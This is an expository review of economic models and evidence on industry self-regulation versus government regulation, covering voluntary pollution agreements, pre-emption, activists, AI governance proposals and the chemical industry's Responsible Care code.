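Saglam assumes that legislators can't reliably work out the firm's costs from its price, but other economists have studied firms that restrain themselves to signal their costs. In a 2005 model by Anthony Heyes, firms with high compliance costs self-regulate to reveal those costs and obtain laxer rules. In Vincenzo Denicolò's 2008 model, self-regulation leads to stricter rules. A firm that can comply more cheaply than its rival does more than the law requires, which persuades the regulator that strict standards are affordable, and the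 rival then has to meet them too.

### Bargaining over a voluntary agreement

Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli studied voluntary pollution agreements in 1998. According to *Government Standards, Activists, and the Prospects for Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2015), which summarises this line of work, meaningful self-regulation emerges only when there is a credible threat that the government will intervene if it fails.

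An example shows why, and also why a threat doesn't determine how much the firm will do. Suppose a factory's neighbours gain 20 from each unit of pollution it cleans up. A law would make it clean up 10 units. Cleaning up *a* units costs the firm *a*² under the law, but only 0.8*a*² if it can choose its own methods. The law would cost the firm 100 and bring neighbours 200, for a net benefit of 100.

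The firm will accept a voluntary agreement if 0.8a² is no more than 100 times the chance that the law passes. A regulator who cares about the net benefit will accept one if 20a − 0.8a² is at least 100 times that chance.

| Chance of a law | Least the regulator would accept | Most the firm would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.0 | 5.0 |
| 50% | 2.8 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 6.9 | 11.2 |

With no threat of a law, the firm cleans up nothing. With a 50% chance of a law, any agreement to clean up between 2.8 and 7.9 units leaves neither side worse off than waiting for the legislature. If the regulator can make the final offer, the firm cleans up 7.9 units and the net benefit is 108, more than the law would bring. If the firm can make the final offer, it cleans up 2.8 units and the net benefit is 50, which also counts as a successful voluntary agreement.

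The regulator in the example never accepts an agreement worse than trying for a law that might not pass. A regulator that wanted to announce a success, or that had come to serve the firm's interests, might accept a worse one.

There is some evidence that firms respond to contact with the authorities. Volden and Wiseman cite a study by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, which found that firms were more likely to audit their own environmental compliance if the government had recently taken enforcement measures against them.

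### Cleaning up to keep opponents at home

A firm can also act without an agreement. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett assume that citizens have to pay to organise before they can press for a law. The firm can then clean up just enough that citizens no longer find it worth paying to organise.

Suppose the factory's neighbours would have to spend 60 to get the law passed, and the firm would spend 20 opposing it. After a fight, the neighbours would have 200 − 60 = 140 and the firm would have lost 100 + 20 = 120, for a total gain of only 20. Now suppose the firm cleans up 7 units first. The law would then bring the neighbours only 3 more units, worth 60, which is what they would have to spend to get it passed. They don't pursue it, and their 7 units, worth 140, leave them as well off as after a fight. The firm has spent only 39, so the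 total gain is 101.

Here pre-emption raises welfare, because it gets most of the benefit of the law without the cost of the fight. The neighbours can't lose if they judge the situation correctly, since they could always have chosen to fight. But they get less when organising is harder. If organising costs them 160, the firm needs to clean up only 2 units. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett also found signs of pre-emption in American data on toxic chemicals. Releases fell more where the threat of regulation, measured by membership of conservation groups, was stronger.

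The conclusion changes if the firm can go back on its decision. A law stays in force after the campaign for it has disbanded, but the firm can then abandon a voluntary programme. The neighbours would have neither the law nor the clean-up, and would have to pay another 60 to campaign again.

It also changes if the neighbours misjudge how much the firm has done. Suppose they think it has cleaned up 7 units when the true figure is 3. A law would bring them another 140 for an outlay of 60, but they don't know this, so they don't press for one. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, which examines how corporate practices affect support for legislation, notes that the welfare benefits of crowding out law depend on the initiative being genuine, and may be smaller than those of government regulation.

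A voluntary standard can weaken a law even when the regulator has full information about it. In a 2000 article on product quality, Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell showed that if the firm with the better product commits to a quality level before the regulator sets a minimum standard, the regulator sets a weaker standard than it otherwise would, and welfare falls. Because the firm's quality is already fixed, a strict standard can no longer push it to improve, so the regulator has less to gain from one.

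*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models a firm that faces activists who can boycott it and a regulator who may eventually act. Without a regulator, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the firm and helps activists, who boycott the firm until it gives in. With a regulator, the firm benefits and the activists lose. The firm regulates itself to forestall the government, and activists keep up their boycotts to make government action more likely. The paper finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. Delay matters more when the harm is serious or can't be undone.

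### Do modest rules weaken support for strict ones?

The factory's neighbours had to judge whether 7 units were enough. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) used survey experiments to test how real voters, environmental activists and government officials make such judgments. These are the groups whose demands a firm would need to soften.

The researchers first asked people how strongly they supported a strict measure, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drinks. They then described a voluntary programme and asked again. The programmes differed in depth (for example, a promise of packaging with 70% recycled content or only 30%) and in breadth (whether all companies in the industry took part or only half).

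Modest programmes reduced support for strict regulation in all three groups, and did so most when every company joined. The researchers then used simulations to estimate how often supporters of regulation would win.

| Voluntary programme | Supporters of regulation prevail |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| All companies, shallow | 16% |
| All companies, deep | 4% |

The shallow programme has about four-fifths of the political effect of the deep one (52 percentage points compared with 64). An industry that wants only to avoid a law therefore has little reason to pay for the deeper programme. Malhotra writes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective", where greenwashing means making a weak environmental effort look strong. Malhotra suggests that people may care so much about breadth because a rule that covers a whole industry looks like a true substitute for a law.

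These results weaken the argument that pre-emption can't hurt the people it pacifies. The argument depends on those people comparing what firms are doing with what a law would achieve, but participants in these experiments paid more attention to how many firms had signed up. An SRO with weak rules could therefore reduce support for a law if every major firm were a member. However, the percentages come from simulations based on survey answers, and respondents heard only a short description of each programme. In a real dispute, opponents would point out the programme's weaknesses.

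Other experiments have found the opposite effect. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Announcements that companies had changed their practices could increase support for legislation, although the effect depended on people's political views. These results may be compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues, who asked about laws much stricter than the voluntary programme, while these studies asked about laws requiring what companies had already begun to do. A company that adopts a practice shows that it is feasible, which helps the case for requiring it of everyone, but it may also make a more drastic law seem unnecessary.

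### Activists as monitors

Malhotra suggests that outside bodies audit what companies do and tell the public. Volden and Wiseman ask when activists would do this and whether it could discipline a firm without any threat of a law. In their model, the government can announce a high standard but can enforce only a low one. A firm chooses high or low quality, which buyers can't see, and sells for two periods. Between the periods, an activist can investigate and publish what it finds.

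High quality raises what buyers will pay by 1. If the government has endorsed the high standard, the increase is 2, because buyers take the endorsement as a sign that the quality is worth having. If buyers could see quality, the firm would produce high quality whenever the extra cost per item was below 1, or below 2 with the endorsement. But buyers can't see it, so without an activist the firm produces low quality whatever standard the government announces.

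The activist's effort, e, must be at least 2. Buyers ignore the report with probability 1/e, believe a mistaken report with probability 1/(2e), and otherwise learn the truth. At the lowest effort, they learn the truth only a quarter of the time. An activist who cares a great deal about informing the public will work hard enough to make the firm choose high quality. One who cares little may expose a bad firm but won't deter it. If the activist's concern is in between, the firm sometimes produces high quality.

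The government's unenforced standard makes the activist's work easier. Suppose the price buyers would pay for the first low-quality item exceeds its cost by 2, high quality adds 0.3 to the cost, and buyers initially think there is a 75% chance that quality is high. Without the endorsement, the activist needs an effort of about 5.5 to make high quality as profitable as low, which gives buyers a 73% chance of learning the truth. With the endorsement, an effort of 3 and a 50% chance are enough, because the firm has more to lose from exposure.

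Environmental groups have scrutinized both timber companies and tuna producers. After boycotts in the 1980s, timber companies began advertising their harvesting as environmentally friendly, and in 1991 a report by the British branch of the World Wildlife Fund showed that several of these claims were misleading or false. The Earth Island Institute published images of dolphins that had died in StarKist's tuna fishing. StarKist had broken no law and had never claimed that its tuna was dolphin-safe, but the images contradicted its wholesome reputation and hurt its business.

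In these cases, buyers cared about trees and dolphins that they would never see. Activists in the model can influence firms only through buyers' reactions, so they can do little about harm to outsiders that buyers are willing to overlook. Volden and Wiseman also assume that buyers trust the government's judgment about which qualities matter. If buyers don't, an announced but unenforced standard adds less to the price of a good product, and the firm loses less when an activist reports that it has fallen short.

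## When does self-regulation do better than government regulation?

A government that can threaten an industry with a law can also write the rules itself. Gehrig and Jost begin their comparison with a regulator who knows everything the firms know and can check them at no cost. This regulator can impose the club's standard by law, and can also do things the club wouldn't, such as lowering the price. Self-regulation can therefore do as well as government regulation, but no better, when both have the same knowledge and costs.

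The case for self-regulation therefore depends on firms knowing something the government doesn't, or being able to do something more cheaply. Gehrig and Jost leave out the cost of the government's own checks, but they note that including it would favour the club. In their model with two firms and half the customers moving, better quality raises total surplus by about 0.042 per firm before the cost of checks. The club's checks cost 0.005 in the earlier example. If the government's checks cost more than 0.042, the law would do more harm than good.

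A government that can't check quality until after the first period of sales also needs a fine. A firm that expected no punishment would choose a quality of 0.125 instead of 0.25 and gain 0.0156, a quarter of its honest profit, so the fine has to be larger than this gain.

### When only firms know what quality costs

Suppose now that a quality of q costs b × q². Firms know b, and the regulator knows only its average. A club can match its standard to the cost, while a law has to fix one standard in advance. With the same numbers as before (y = r = 1), the club chooses a quality of 1/(4b), and the fixed standard that brings firms the highest expected profit is 1/(4 × average b). Leaving out the cost of checks, expected profits are

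self-regulation: (average of 1/b) / 16

fixed standard: (1 / average of b) / 16.

If b is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average of 1/b is 1.33, while 1 over the average of b is 1, so firms earn a third more under self-regulation. The average of 1/b can never be less than 1 over the average of b, because a fall in b raises 1/b by more than an equal rise in b lowers it.

The first two rows of the table show this result. The third shows what a regulator who cared only about buyers would do if firms had to break even on average.

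| | Price | Quality if b = 0.5 | Quality if b = 1.5 | Average profit | Average gain to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club's standard | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.017 |
| Fixed standard that maximises profits | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0.008 |
| Fixed price and standard that are best for buyers | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.044 |

Gehrig and Jost prove their result for a regulator who counts only profits, and they conclude that only a regulator who gives profits enough weight should prefer self-regulation. As the third row shows, a club adapts well to costs but keeps the monopoly price, while a regulator who adapts badly can still more than double buyers' gains by lowering the price and requiring better quality.

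How much weight a regulator must give buyers before it prefers the law depends on how one measures welfare. As Gehrig and Jost's regulator gives more weight to buyers, it counts less of the firms' revenue but still subtracts all of their costs, which makes the club look worse. Total surplus counts profits and buyers' gains equally. By that measure, the club produces 0.096 per firm after its fee of 0.005, and the best fixed price and standard set by law produce 0.072. In this example, a regulator would have to value buyers' gains about three times as highly as profits before it preferred the law.

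The uncertainty about costs also has to be large. If b were equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1, knowing its value would raise profits by only 0.0006 per firm, less than the club's fee. The model also favors self-regulation by assuming that each firm has its own island, so firms don't compete. A club whose members compete could use its standard to keep rivals out, as Leland feared.

### When nobody knows what a law will do

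Firms may also be better at adjusting a rule once its effects become clear. Grajzl and Murrell (2007), in *Allocating lawmaking powers*, base their comparison on this advantage. They assume that a law passes as an outline, with the details filled in later by an agency under government regulation or by the industry under self-regulation.

In the model, producers want a rule's strength, L, to equal p, and consumers want it to equal c.

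1. The legislature passes a law of strength A = αc + (1 − α)p, where α is the weight that consumers carry in government. If the industry has bought the government, α is near 0, and if the government is populist, α is near 1.
2. The law's effect turns out to differ from A by a random amount, ε, which has a variance of σ².
3. The government and the producers bargain over an amendment, whichever of them has the authority to make it. Consumers take no part. An amendment of size Δ costs γΔ², and γ is higher for the government, because its procedures are more formal and it knows less about the industry.

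The rule ends up at

L = [γ(A + ε) + (A + p)/2] / (1 + γ).

The term (A + p)/2 is the point halfway between what the government wants and what producers want. The two regimes lead to different rules only because γ differs. Cheap amendments undo more of the surprise, which is good for everyone, but they also let the bargain pull the law further towards the producers. Counting producers and consumers equally, Grajzl and Murrell find that self-regulation produces higher welfare when

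σ²/(p − c)² + ¾α² − ½α > 0.

If consumers and producers have equal weight in government (α = ½), the last two terms add up to −1/16, so self-regulation does better only if the first term exceeds 1/16. That means the typical surprise, σ, must be more than a quarter of the gap between what the two sides want. The threshold for the first term is highest at α = ⅓, where it is 1/12. It then falls to zero at α = ⅔, and above that level self-regulation always does better.

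To see where these numbers come from, suppose consumers want a rule of strength 10 and producers want 6, so the best compromise is 8. Let γ be 1 for the industry and 3 for the government. The third and fourth columns show the final rule when the law has no surprises.

| Consumers' weight, α | Law as passed | Final rule under self-regulation | Final rule under government regulation | Self-regulation wins if σ exceeds |
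|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 0 |
| ⅓ | 7.33 | 7.00 | 7.17 | 1.15 |
| ½ | 8.00 | 7.50 | 7.75 | 1.00 |
| ⅔ | 8.67 | 8.00 | 8.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.00 | 9.50 | wins even with no surprises |

When α is ⅓, the law is already too weak, and bargaining weakens it further. An agency that finds the law hard to amend concedes less, which protects the public. When α is 1, the law is too strong for society as a whole because it doesn't account for producers' losses. Bargaining moves it back towards 8, and moves it further when the law is easy to amend.

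The formula mostly implies that political polarisation makes self-regulation relatively less efficient, although the paper's abstract lists it as a factor in self-regulation's favour. A wider gap between p and c shrinks the first term, which makes the condition harder to meet whenever α is below ⅔. Grajzl and Murrell say the same when they discuss the result. A wider gap increases self-regulation's advantage only when α is above ⅔, where self-regulation does better anyway.

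Grajzl and Murrell's result depends on their assumption that the industry has a lower γ. If the government could amend its rules as easily as the industry, the two regimes would produce the same welfare, much as in Gehrig and Jost's benchmark. Grajzl and Murrell also address only who should write the detailed rules, not enforcement, and an industry could write better rules than a government but enforce them less well.

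### Which regime governments choose

A government may not choose the regime that is best for society. When it has the authority to amend the law, producers who want a change must offer it something in return, perhaps money or political favours. Under self-regulation, producers have that authority, and a government that wants a change must make the offer. These transfers between the two sides don't affect total welfare, but they make a self-interested government reluctant to delegate.

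In the example, the government delegates only if σ exceeds about 5.3α. When α is ½, self-regulation is better for society if σ is above 1, but the government keeps control until σ reaches 2.65. When the industry dominates, the government makes the opposite mistake. If α is 0.1, it delegates when σ is above 0.53, although self-regulation is better for society only above 0.82.

Grajzl and Murrell conclude that needless government regulation is likely to be more common than needless self-regulation if populist and industry-friendly governments face similar uncertainty. Needless self-regulation may be more common than their model implies because, as Ogus mentions, a government can take political credit for a scheme that appears to protect consumers, while the costs of self-regulation never appear in its public accounts.

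In the early twentieth century, the United States set up government commissions to regulate railways, food and finance. In the 1930s, President Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal let industries write many of their own codes and exempted those codes from antitrust law. Grajzl and Murrell consider both choices reasonable. In the 1930s, nobody knew how the new institutions would work, and people broadly agreed on the need for recovery, so σ was large and the gap between p and c was small.

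The New Deal's farm laws remained in force after those conditions had passed. They authorised marketing orders, which let boards of growers and handlers limit the amount of fruit and vegetables sent to market. The government introduced 17 of these orders in the 1930s, and by 1981 there were 48, covering more than half of American fruit and vegetables. By then officials knew how the orders worked, and the orders mainly raised farmers' incomes at consumers' expense. Grajzl and Murrell see this as needless self-regulation. Their example of needless government regulation is the former communist countries, where voters wanted state control of business and governments kept licences and inspections for routine matters that other countries left to industry bodies.

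These histories fit the model, but Grajzl and Murrell judge the size of σ, α and the gap for each period instead of measuring them, and other economists are more critical of the New Deal's codes. A survey of alcohol advertising in 1996 provides more systematic evidence. Of the 77 countries Grajzl and Murrell analysed, 39 relied on government regulation, 17 on self-regulation and 21 on a mixture. Countries with English-style common law used self-regulation more than those with French-style civil law. They had predicted this because common-law judges have more discretion, which makes the effects of a statute harder to foresee. The result supports the model's account of what governments choose, but doesn't show that the choice raised welfare.

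### When new products arrive quickly

Another disadvantage of government regulation is delay. Grajzl and Murrell summarise a 2003 model by the economist Christodoulos Stefanadis, in which government regulation slows innovation because official procedures take time. Letting the industry regulate itself removes the delay.

The faster an industry innovates, the more it loses by waiting for official approval. Suppose that approval takes a year and that each new service is equally valuable to society every year until a better one replaces it. Waiting then loses a tenth of the value of a service that would have lasted ten years, and half the value of one that would have lasted two.

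Fast innovation may also make the self-regulator behave better. In Stefanadis's model, the industry regulates itself partly to keep the government out. Suppose firms could gain 40 once by abusing their powers, after which the government would take over permanently. Suppose also that income next year is worth 90% as much to them as income today. If their products change quickly and avoiding government delay is worth 10 a year, the takeover would cost them 90, which is more than they would gain from the abuse. If their products rarely change and avoiding delay is worth only 3 a year, the takeover would cost them 27, so they would profit from the abuse.

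A year of official testing may be worth the wait because it can reveal that a service is dangerous. In the example, the delay is worthwhile if it prevents harm averaging more than 10 per service. When the industry decides how much testing to do, it has no reason to count harm to people who aren't customers.

### Harm to people outside the industry

Clubs and SROs police their members mainly because they fear losing customers. People who live near a factory can't threaten to take their business elsewhere, so self-regulation has the most difficulty preventing harm to outsiders, even where firms know far more than the government.

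The two considerations trade off in a fishery, for example. Suppose fishermen sell at a fixed world price, and a catch of Q tonnes is worth 10Q − Q²/2 to them before counting any harm. Each tonne does x of harm to other fishermen, because it leaves fewer fish in the sea, and e of harm to outsiders, perhaps because the nets kill dolphins. The best catch is 10 − x − e tonnes. A catch g tonnes above or below this reduces total welfare by g²/2.

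The fishermen know x. If they agree on a common limit, like those in Port Lincoln, they choose 10 − x. This limit accounts for the harm they do to one another but not the harm to outsiders, so the catch is e tonnes too high. The government knows e but only the average of x, so it charges each fisherman a fee of e plus that average. If x is equally likely to be 1 or 5, the average is 3, so the fee is always off by 2 and the catch is 2 tonnes too high or too low.

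| Harm to outsiders per tonne, e | Loss under self-regulation | Loss under the government's fee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 2 |

Self-regulation does better as long as the harm the fishermen ignore is smaller than the government's mistake. But if the fishermen had market power, they might hold the catch 3 tonnes below 10 − x to raise the price. With no harm to outsiders, this would reduce welfare by 4.5. If e were 3, the cartel's restriction would exactly offset the harm. This works only for harm that depends on the size of the catch, so the cartel would still have no reason to buy nets that spare dolphins.

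The two regimes can also work together. If the government charges the fishermen e per tonne and lets them agree on their own limit, they will choose the best catch, 10 − x − e, without the government having to learn x. Firms deal with the harm they do to one another, and the charge makes them take account of the harm they do to everyone else. But the government has to know e, and an industry that knows more about e has no wish to reveal it.

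*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives examples of AI systems that harm outsiders in ways they can't easily see. A company may train a model on data copied from the web, reducing the privacy of people who have never used its products. A system may draw a false conclusion about someone, who suffers for it and never learns why. Audits and certificates help because they are expensive for a badly run company to fake. But the paper argues that where the harm to outsiders is large and well hidden, disclosure won't give companies enough reason to prevent it, and the law has to make them liable.

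Liability works like the fee in the fishery, except that firms pay after the harm. It also works only if victims know whom to sue. A person who never learns that a system misjudged them can't go to court, so secrecy weakens liability as well as disclosure. Grajzl and Baniak (2009), in *Industry self-regulation, subversion of public institutions, and social control of torts*, point out that self-regulation, like government regulation, acts before the harm is done, and that the industry has better information than a government regulator. They add that bias towards the industry also occurs in courts and agencies if firms can put pressure on the people who decide.

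Ogus suggests that self-regulation may suit cases where those who create a risk can bargain easily with those who bear it, such as safety at work. Workers aren't customers, but they know the dangers and can negotiate as a group. The research he cites found that local safety agreements between employers and workers worked when they were tied to national standards and both sides knew that someone would enforce them. Workers in small or non-union firms became less well protected. Bystanders to a pollution accident, or people whose data a company has copied, are usually even less organised than those workers.

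### Governments that are captured, slow and ill-informed

Even if firms neglect outsiders, a government won't necessarily protect them. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) makes this objection to proposals for licensing and auditing AI companies. It argues that supporters of these proposals list the companies' failings but also need to show that the government would do better, when it may lack technical expertise, gather information badly and react too slowly. The paper adds that AI companies sometimes regulate themselves effectively, especially when ordinary users can see the improvement and it matches what the public wants. In most of the hard cases, though, users can't see the improvement. They will leave a chatbot that insults them, but they can't tell how well a company guards against a rare disaster.

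Governments do lack information that companies have. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that AI companies usually keep their data, model designs and training methods private, often as trade secrets. A regulator may have to judge a model from its answers to a limited set of tests, and the regulator bears the burden of proving that the company broke the rules. If a model misbehaves once in every thousand uses on average, a regulator who runs a thousand random tests still has a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

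*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that a specialised private body would know more than a government agency and would make and enforce rules more cheaply. The body would also award a certificate with official standing, and the risk of losing it might influence companies more than an ordinary fine. This is the kind of advantage the economic models require. But a government can reduce its disadvantage by hiring experts or requiring companies to give it access. In Gehrig and Jost's model, a regulator who learns b can again do anything the club can. The size of the information gap therefore depends partly on political choices.

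Capture is a more serious objection, because better information doesn't prevent it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulation tends over time to reflect what concentrated industries want, because they have more money and more at stake than the general public. Fast innovation, poorly informed regulators and a few very rich companies all make this more likely, and AI has all three. The first two are also the usual reasons for preferring self-regulation, so an industry that is hard for a government to regulate well is often one that can easily capture its regulator.

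In Grajzl and Murrell's model, when the industry controls the government completely (α = 0), both regimes produce the rule that producers want, and self-regulation is slightly better because it adapts more easily. But when the industry has only two-thirds of the influence (α = ⅓), the case for government regulation is strongest, because bargaining would weaken the law further and a rigid agency concedes less. Partial capture of the government is therefore a poor reason to let the industry regulate itself.

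Laws often combine government regulation with self-regulation, and can leave some of the details to industry. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the European Union's AI Act relies unusually heavily on technical standards and codes of practice to turn its general requirements into specific duties. Industry helps shape these standards and codes, and companies keep considerable freedom in how they meet the duties.

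In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2023) object to relying heavily on industry standards because many decisions about AI are choices between values, which they think accountable public officials should make. Under their proposal, the government would set the goals and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one. This resembles the fishery, where the government sets the charge and leaves the method to people who know more. Companies would prefer the most lenient regulator, as they do when self-regulators compete, so the government would have to judge whether each licensed regulator was meeting the goals.

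A law that sets a weak minimum for safety can make a product less safe than no law would. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) shows this in a model of two companies that work on an AI product at different stages and choose how much to invest in its performance and safety. Other minimums leave both companies better off than no regulation, because each can rely on the other to do its part, so both would choose such a rule if they could. An industry body could give the same assurance only if its members believed it would enforce the rule.

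Outsiders also need a reason to believe companies' claims. *Beyond Training* rates 20 combinations of policy tools and self-regulation, and does the same for three other ways of governing AI models in use. Self-regulation rates lowest and is the only approach that blocks any tools from working. It blocks three, all of which depend on a trusted third party to certify that a company's claims are true. This result partly follows from the paper's definition of self-regulation, which excludes arrangements with an independent certifier. The paper accepts that an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors might score higher.

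### The conditions compared

The table sets out which regime does better under each condition, other things being equal.

| Condition | Which does better | Model |
|---|---|---|
| The government knows as much as firms and acts as cheaply | Government can at least match the industry | Gehrig and Jost; Grajzl and Murrell |
| Only firms know the cost of quality, and it varies widely | Self-regulation, if profits count for enough | Gehrig and Jost |
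| The regulator cares mainly about buyers | Government, which can also lower the price | Gehrig and Jost |
| A law's effects are hard to predict | Self-regulation | Grajzl and Murrell |
| Producers and consumers want very different rules | Government, unless consumers have more than two-thirds of the influence | Grajzl and Murrell |
| The industry has most of the influence over government, but not all | Government, unless a law's effects are very uncertain | Grajzl and Murrell |
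| The industry controls the government completely | Self-regulation, by a small margin | Grajzl and Murrell |
| New products arrive quickly and approval is slow | Self-regulation, unless the delay prevents enough harm | Stefanadis |
| The harm falls on other firms in the scheme | Self-regulation | Fishery example |
| The harm falls on outsiders and exceeds the government's likely error | Government, or self-regulation with a charge for the harm | Fishery example |

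## Do voluntary codes without penalties change what firms do?

The models predict that a trade code will do little for people outside the trade unless firms that ignore it are punished. The best-studied test is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry adopted in the late 1980s. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during that decade, and that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between companies. Each firm therefore had a reason to care how the others behaved.

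### A code without an iron fist

The code had ten principles and more than 100 management practices. Firms had to set up programmes and employ certain specialists, but they could choose their own targets. A firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The trade association's policy was to expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled anyone.

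Some scholars thought voluntary codes might change what firms do even without penalties. Chief executives could embarrass laggards in closed meetings, managers could come to share new values, and firms could swap methods that cut both costs and waste. If so, members should clean up faster than other firms. Sceptics expected dirty firms to join for the reputational benefit and then make less effort to clean up.

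King and Lenox tested these predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register in which larger plants have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms, from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the firms were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, then compared each plant's emissions with what its size and line of business would predict.

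Members tended to be large, well known and heavily dependent on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. But they were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and they worked in dirtier lines. This pattern is consistent with adverse selection, although firms with poor records may also join to learn from better ones.

Joining did not seem to help. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their lines of business. After 1990, non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about the same pace.

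King and Lenox were cautious about blaming the code. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier. When King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between firms, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant. That method estimates the code's effect only from firms that joined or left during the period, and few did.

### Separating the code from the firms that join

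Since firms choose whether to join, members and non-members would differ even if the code did nothing. The code looks less effective than it is if it attracts firms that struggle to cut pollution and want help, and more effective if it attracts firms that were about to clean up anyway and want the credit. Comparing whole industries is no easier. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the National Academies, finds that American trade associations have imposed environmental codes only where the public already distrusted the industry, so industries with codes differed from the others to begin with.

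Difference-in-differences estimates a code's effect by comparing the change in members' emissions with the change in non-members'. Suppose members' emissions fall from 120 tonnes to 108 after a code begins, while non-members' fall from 80 to 68. Comparing the changes accounts for members' higher emissions at the start and for the cuts non-members made without joining. Both groups cut 12 tonnes, so the code appears to have done nothing. But in percentages members cut 10% and non-members 15%, so the code appears to have done harm. The method works only if the two groups would have changed alike without the code, and the researcher has to decide whether "alike" means in tonnes or in percentages.

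Another method is to use an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join but has no other effect on the plant being studied. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used two sets of instruments. The first was the characteristics of a firm's other plants. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up in New Jersey, joining the code costs the whole company less, but that pressure gives it no new reason to cut pollution at its Louisiana plant. The second set included whether the firm had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed, since existing members became participants unless they left.

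Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, using data from 1988 to 2001 on 3,278 US plants owned by 1,759 firms. They estimated that participation raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants fell by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of reductions.

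However, an instrument magnifies small errors. Suppose plants whose owners were early members are 40 percentage points more likely than other plants to be in the programme, and pollute 6% more. If participation explains the whole difference in pollution, its effect is 6%/0.4, or 15%. But if a third of the difference is due to something else about those owners, the effect is only 10%. The New Jersey argument would also fail if Dow used what it learned there to clean up in Louisiana.

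The size of the estimate has changed across versions of the study. In an earlier draft with 2,735 plants, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no significant average effect on air pollution per employee, with a range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The evidence that the code failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that the code increased it.

The draft also tested a more hopeful theory, that some firms will comply with a code even if others cheat, because they would be hurt most by the law that might replace it. The programme significantly reduced pollution per employee at only about 1% of participating plants.

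None of these methods would detect a benefit that members and non-members shared. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have pushed firms outside it to improve by drawing attention to them. If so, the more the code improved non-members, the less effective it would look when members are compared with them. The industry's faster progress after 1990 isn't enough to show that the code worked, because new federal limits on air pollution arrived in the same decade.

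### What members gained

A code that doesn't reduce pollution can still benefit the firms that adopt it. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm harmed other firms less after the industry formed its self-regulatory programme. King has also written for the Tuck School of Business that Responsible Care seems to have raised chemical firms' share prices by calming public fears.

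Regulators also seem to have become less strict with participants. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that participants had fewer planned inspections (those that don't depend on a plant's current performance) than other plants, and that these inspections may have been more lenient. Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, found a similar reward for joining the 33/50 Program, a voluntary scheme that the US Environmental Protection Agency ran in the early 1990s. They also found evidence that firms joined in the hope of getting this reward.

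Lighter inspection of a code's members makes sense if they pollute less than other firms. If they don't, membership diverts inspectors from plants that need them, which might explain how a voluntary code could raise pollution.

### Why accidents may be different

The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 firms over the same years and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Their instrument for membership was based on federal limits on hazardous air pollutants. Joining costs less for a firm that must cut those pollutants anyway, but the equipment that burns or absorbs fumes does little to prevent falls or tank explosions.

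The table gives accidents per 100 plants a year, from the presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. The second row covers accidents that involved leaks, fires, explosions or high pressure, or that involved breaches of safety rules overlapping with the code.

| Accidents | Members, recorded | Non-members, recorded | Members, estimated without the code | Members, estimated with the code |
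|---|---|---|---|---|
| All serious accidents | 1.59 | 1.12 | 4.31 | 1.32 |
| Process accidents and code breaches | 1.19 | 0.74 | 6.70 | 0.95 |
| Fatal accidents | 0.57 | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.50 |

Members had more accidents than non-members, but Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimate that the code reduced members' accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69%.

That figure is probably too high. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, yet by these estimates there would have been more of them without the code (6.70) than all serious accidents (4.31), which is impossible. The estimates in both rows are significant only at the 10% level, and the one for fatal accidents isn't significant.

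When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead compared members with non-members that had similar observable characteristics, the reduction was 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The recorded rate was 1.59, so this implies a fall of a little under 30%, from 2.25. That would still save about $180 million a year. But matching can't correct for differences that the data don't record, such as how seriously managers already took safety.

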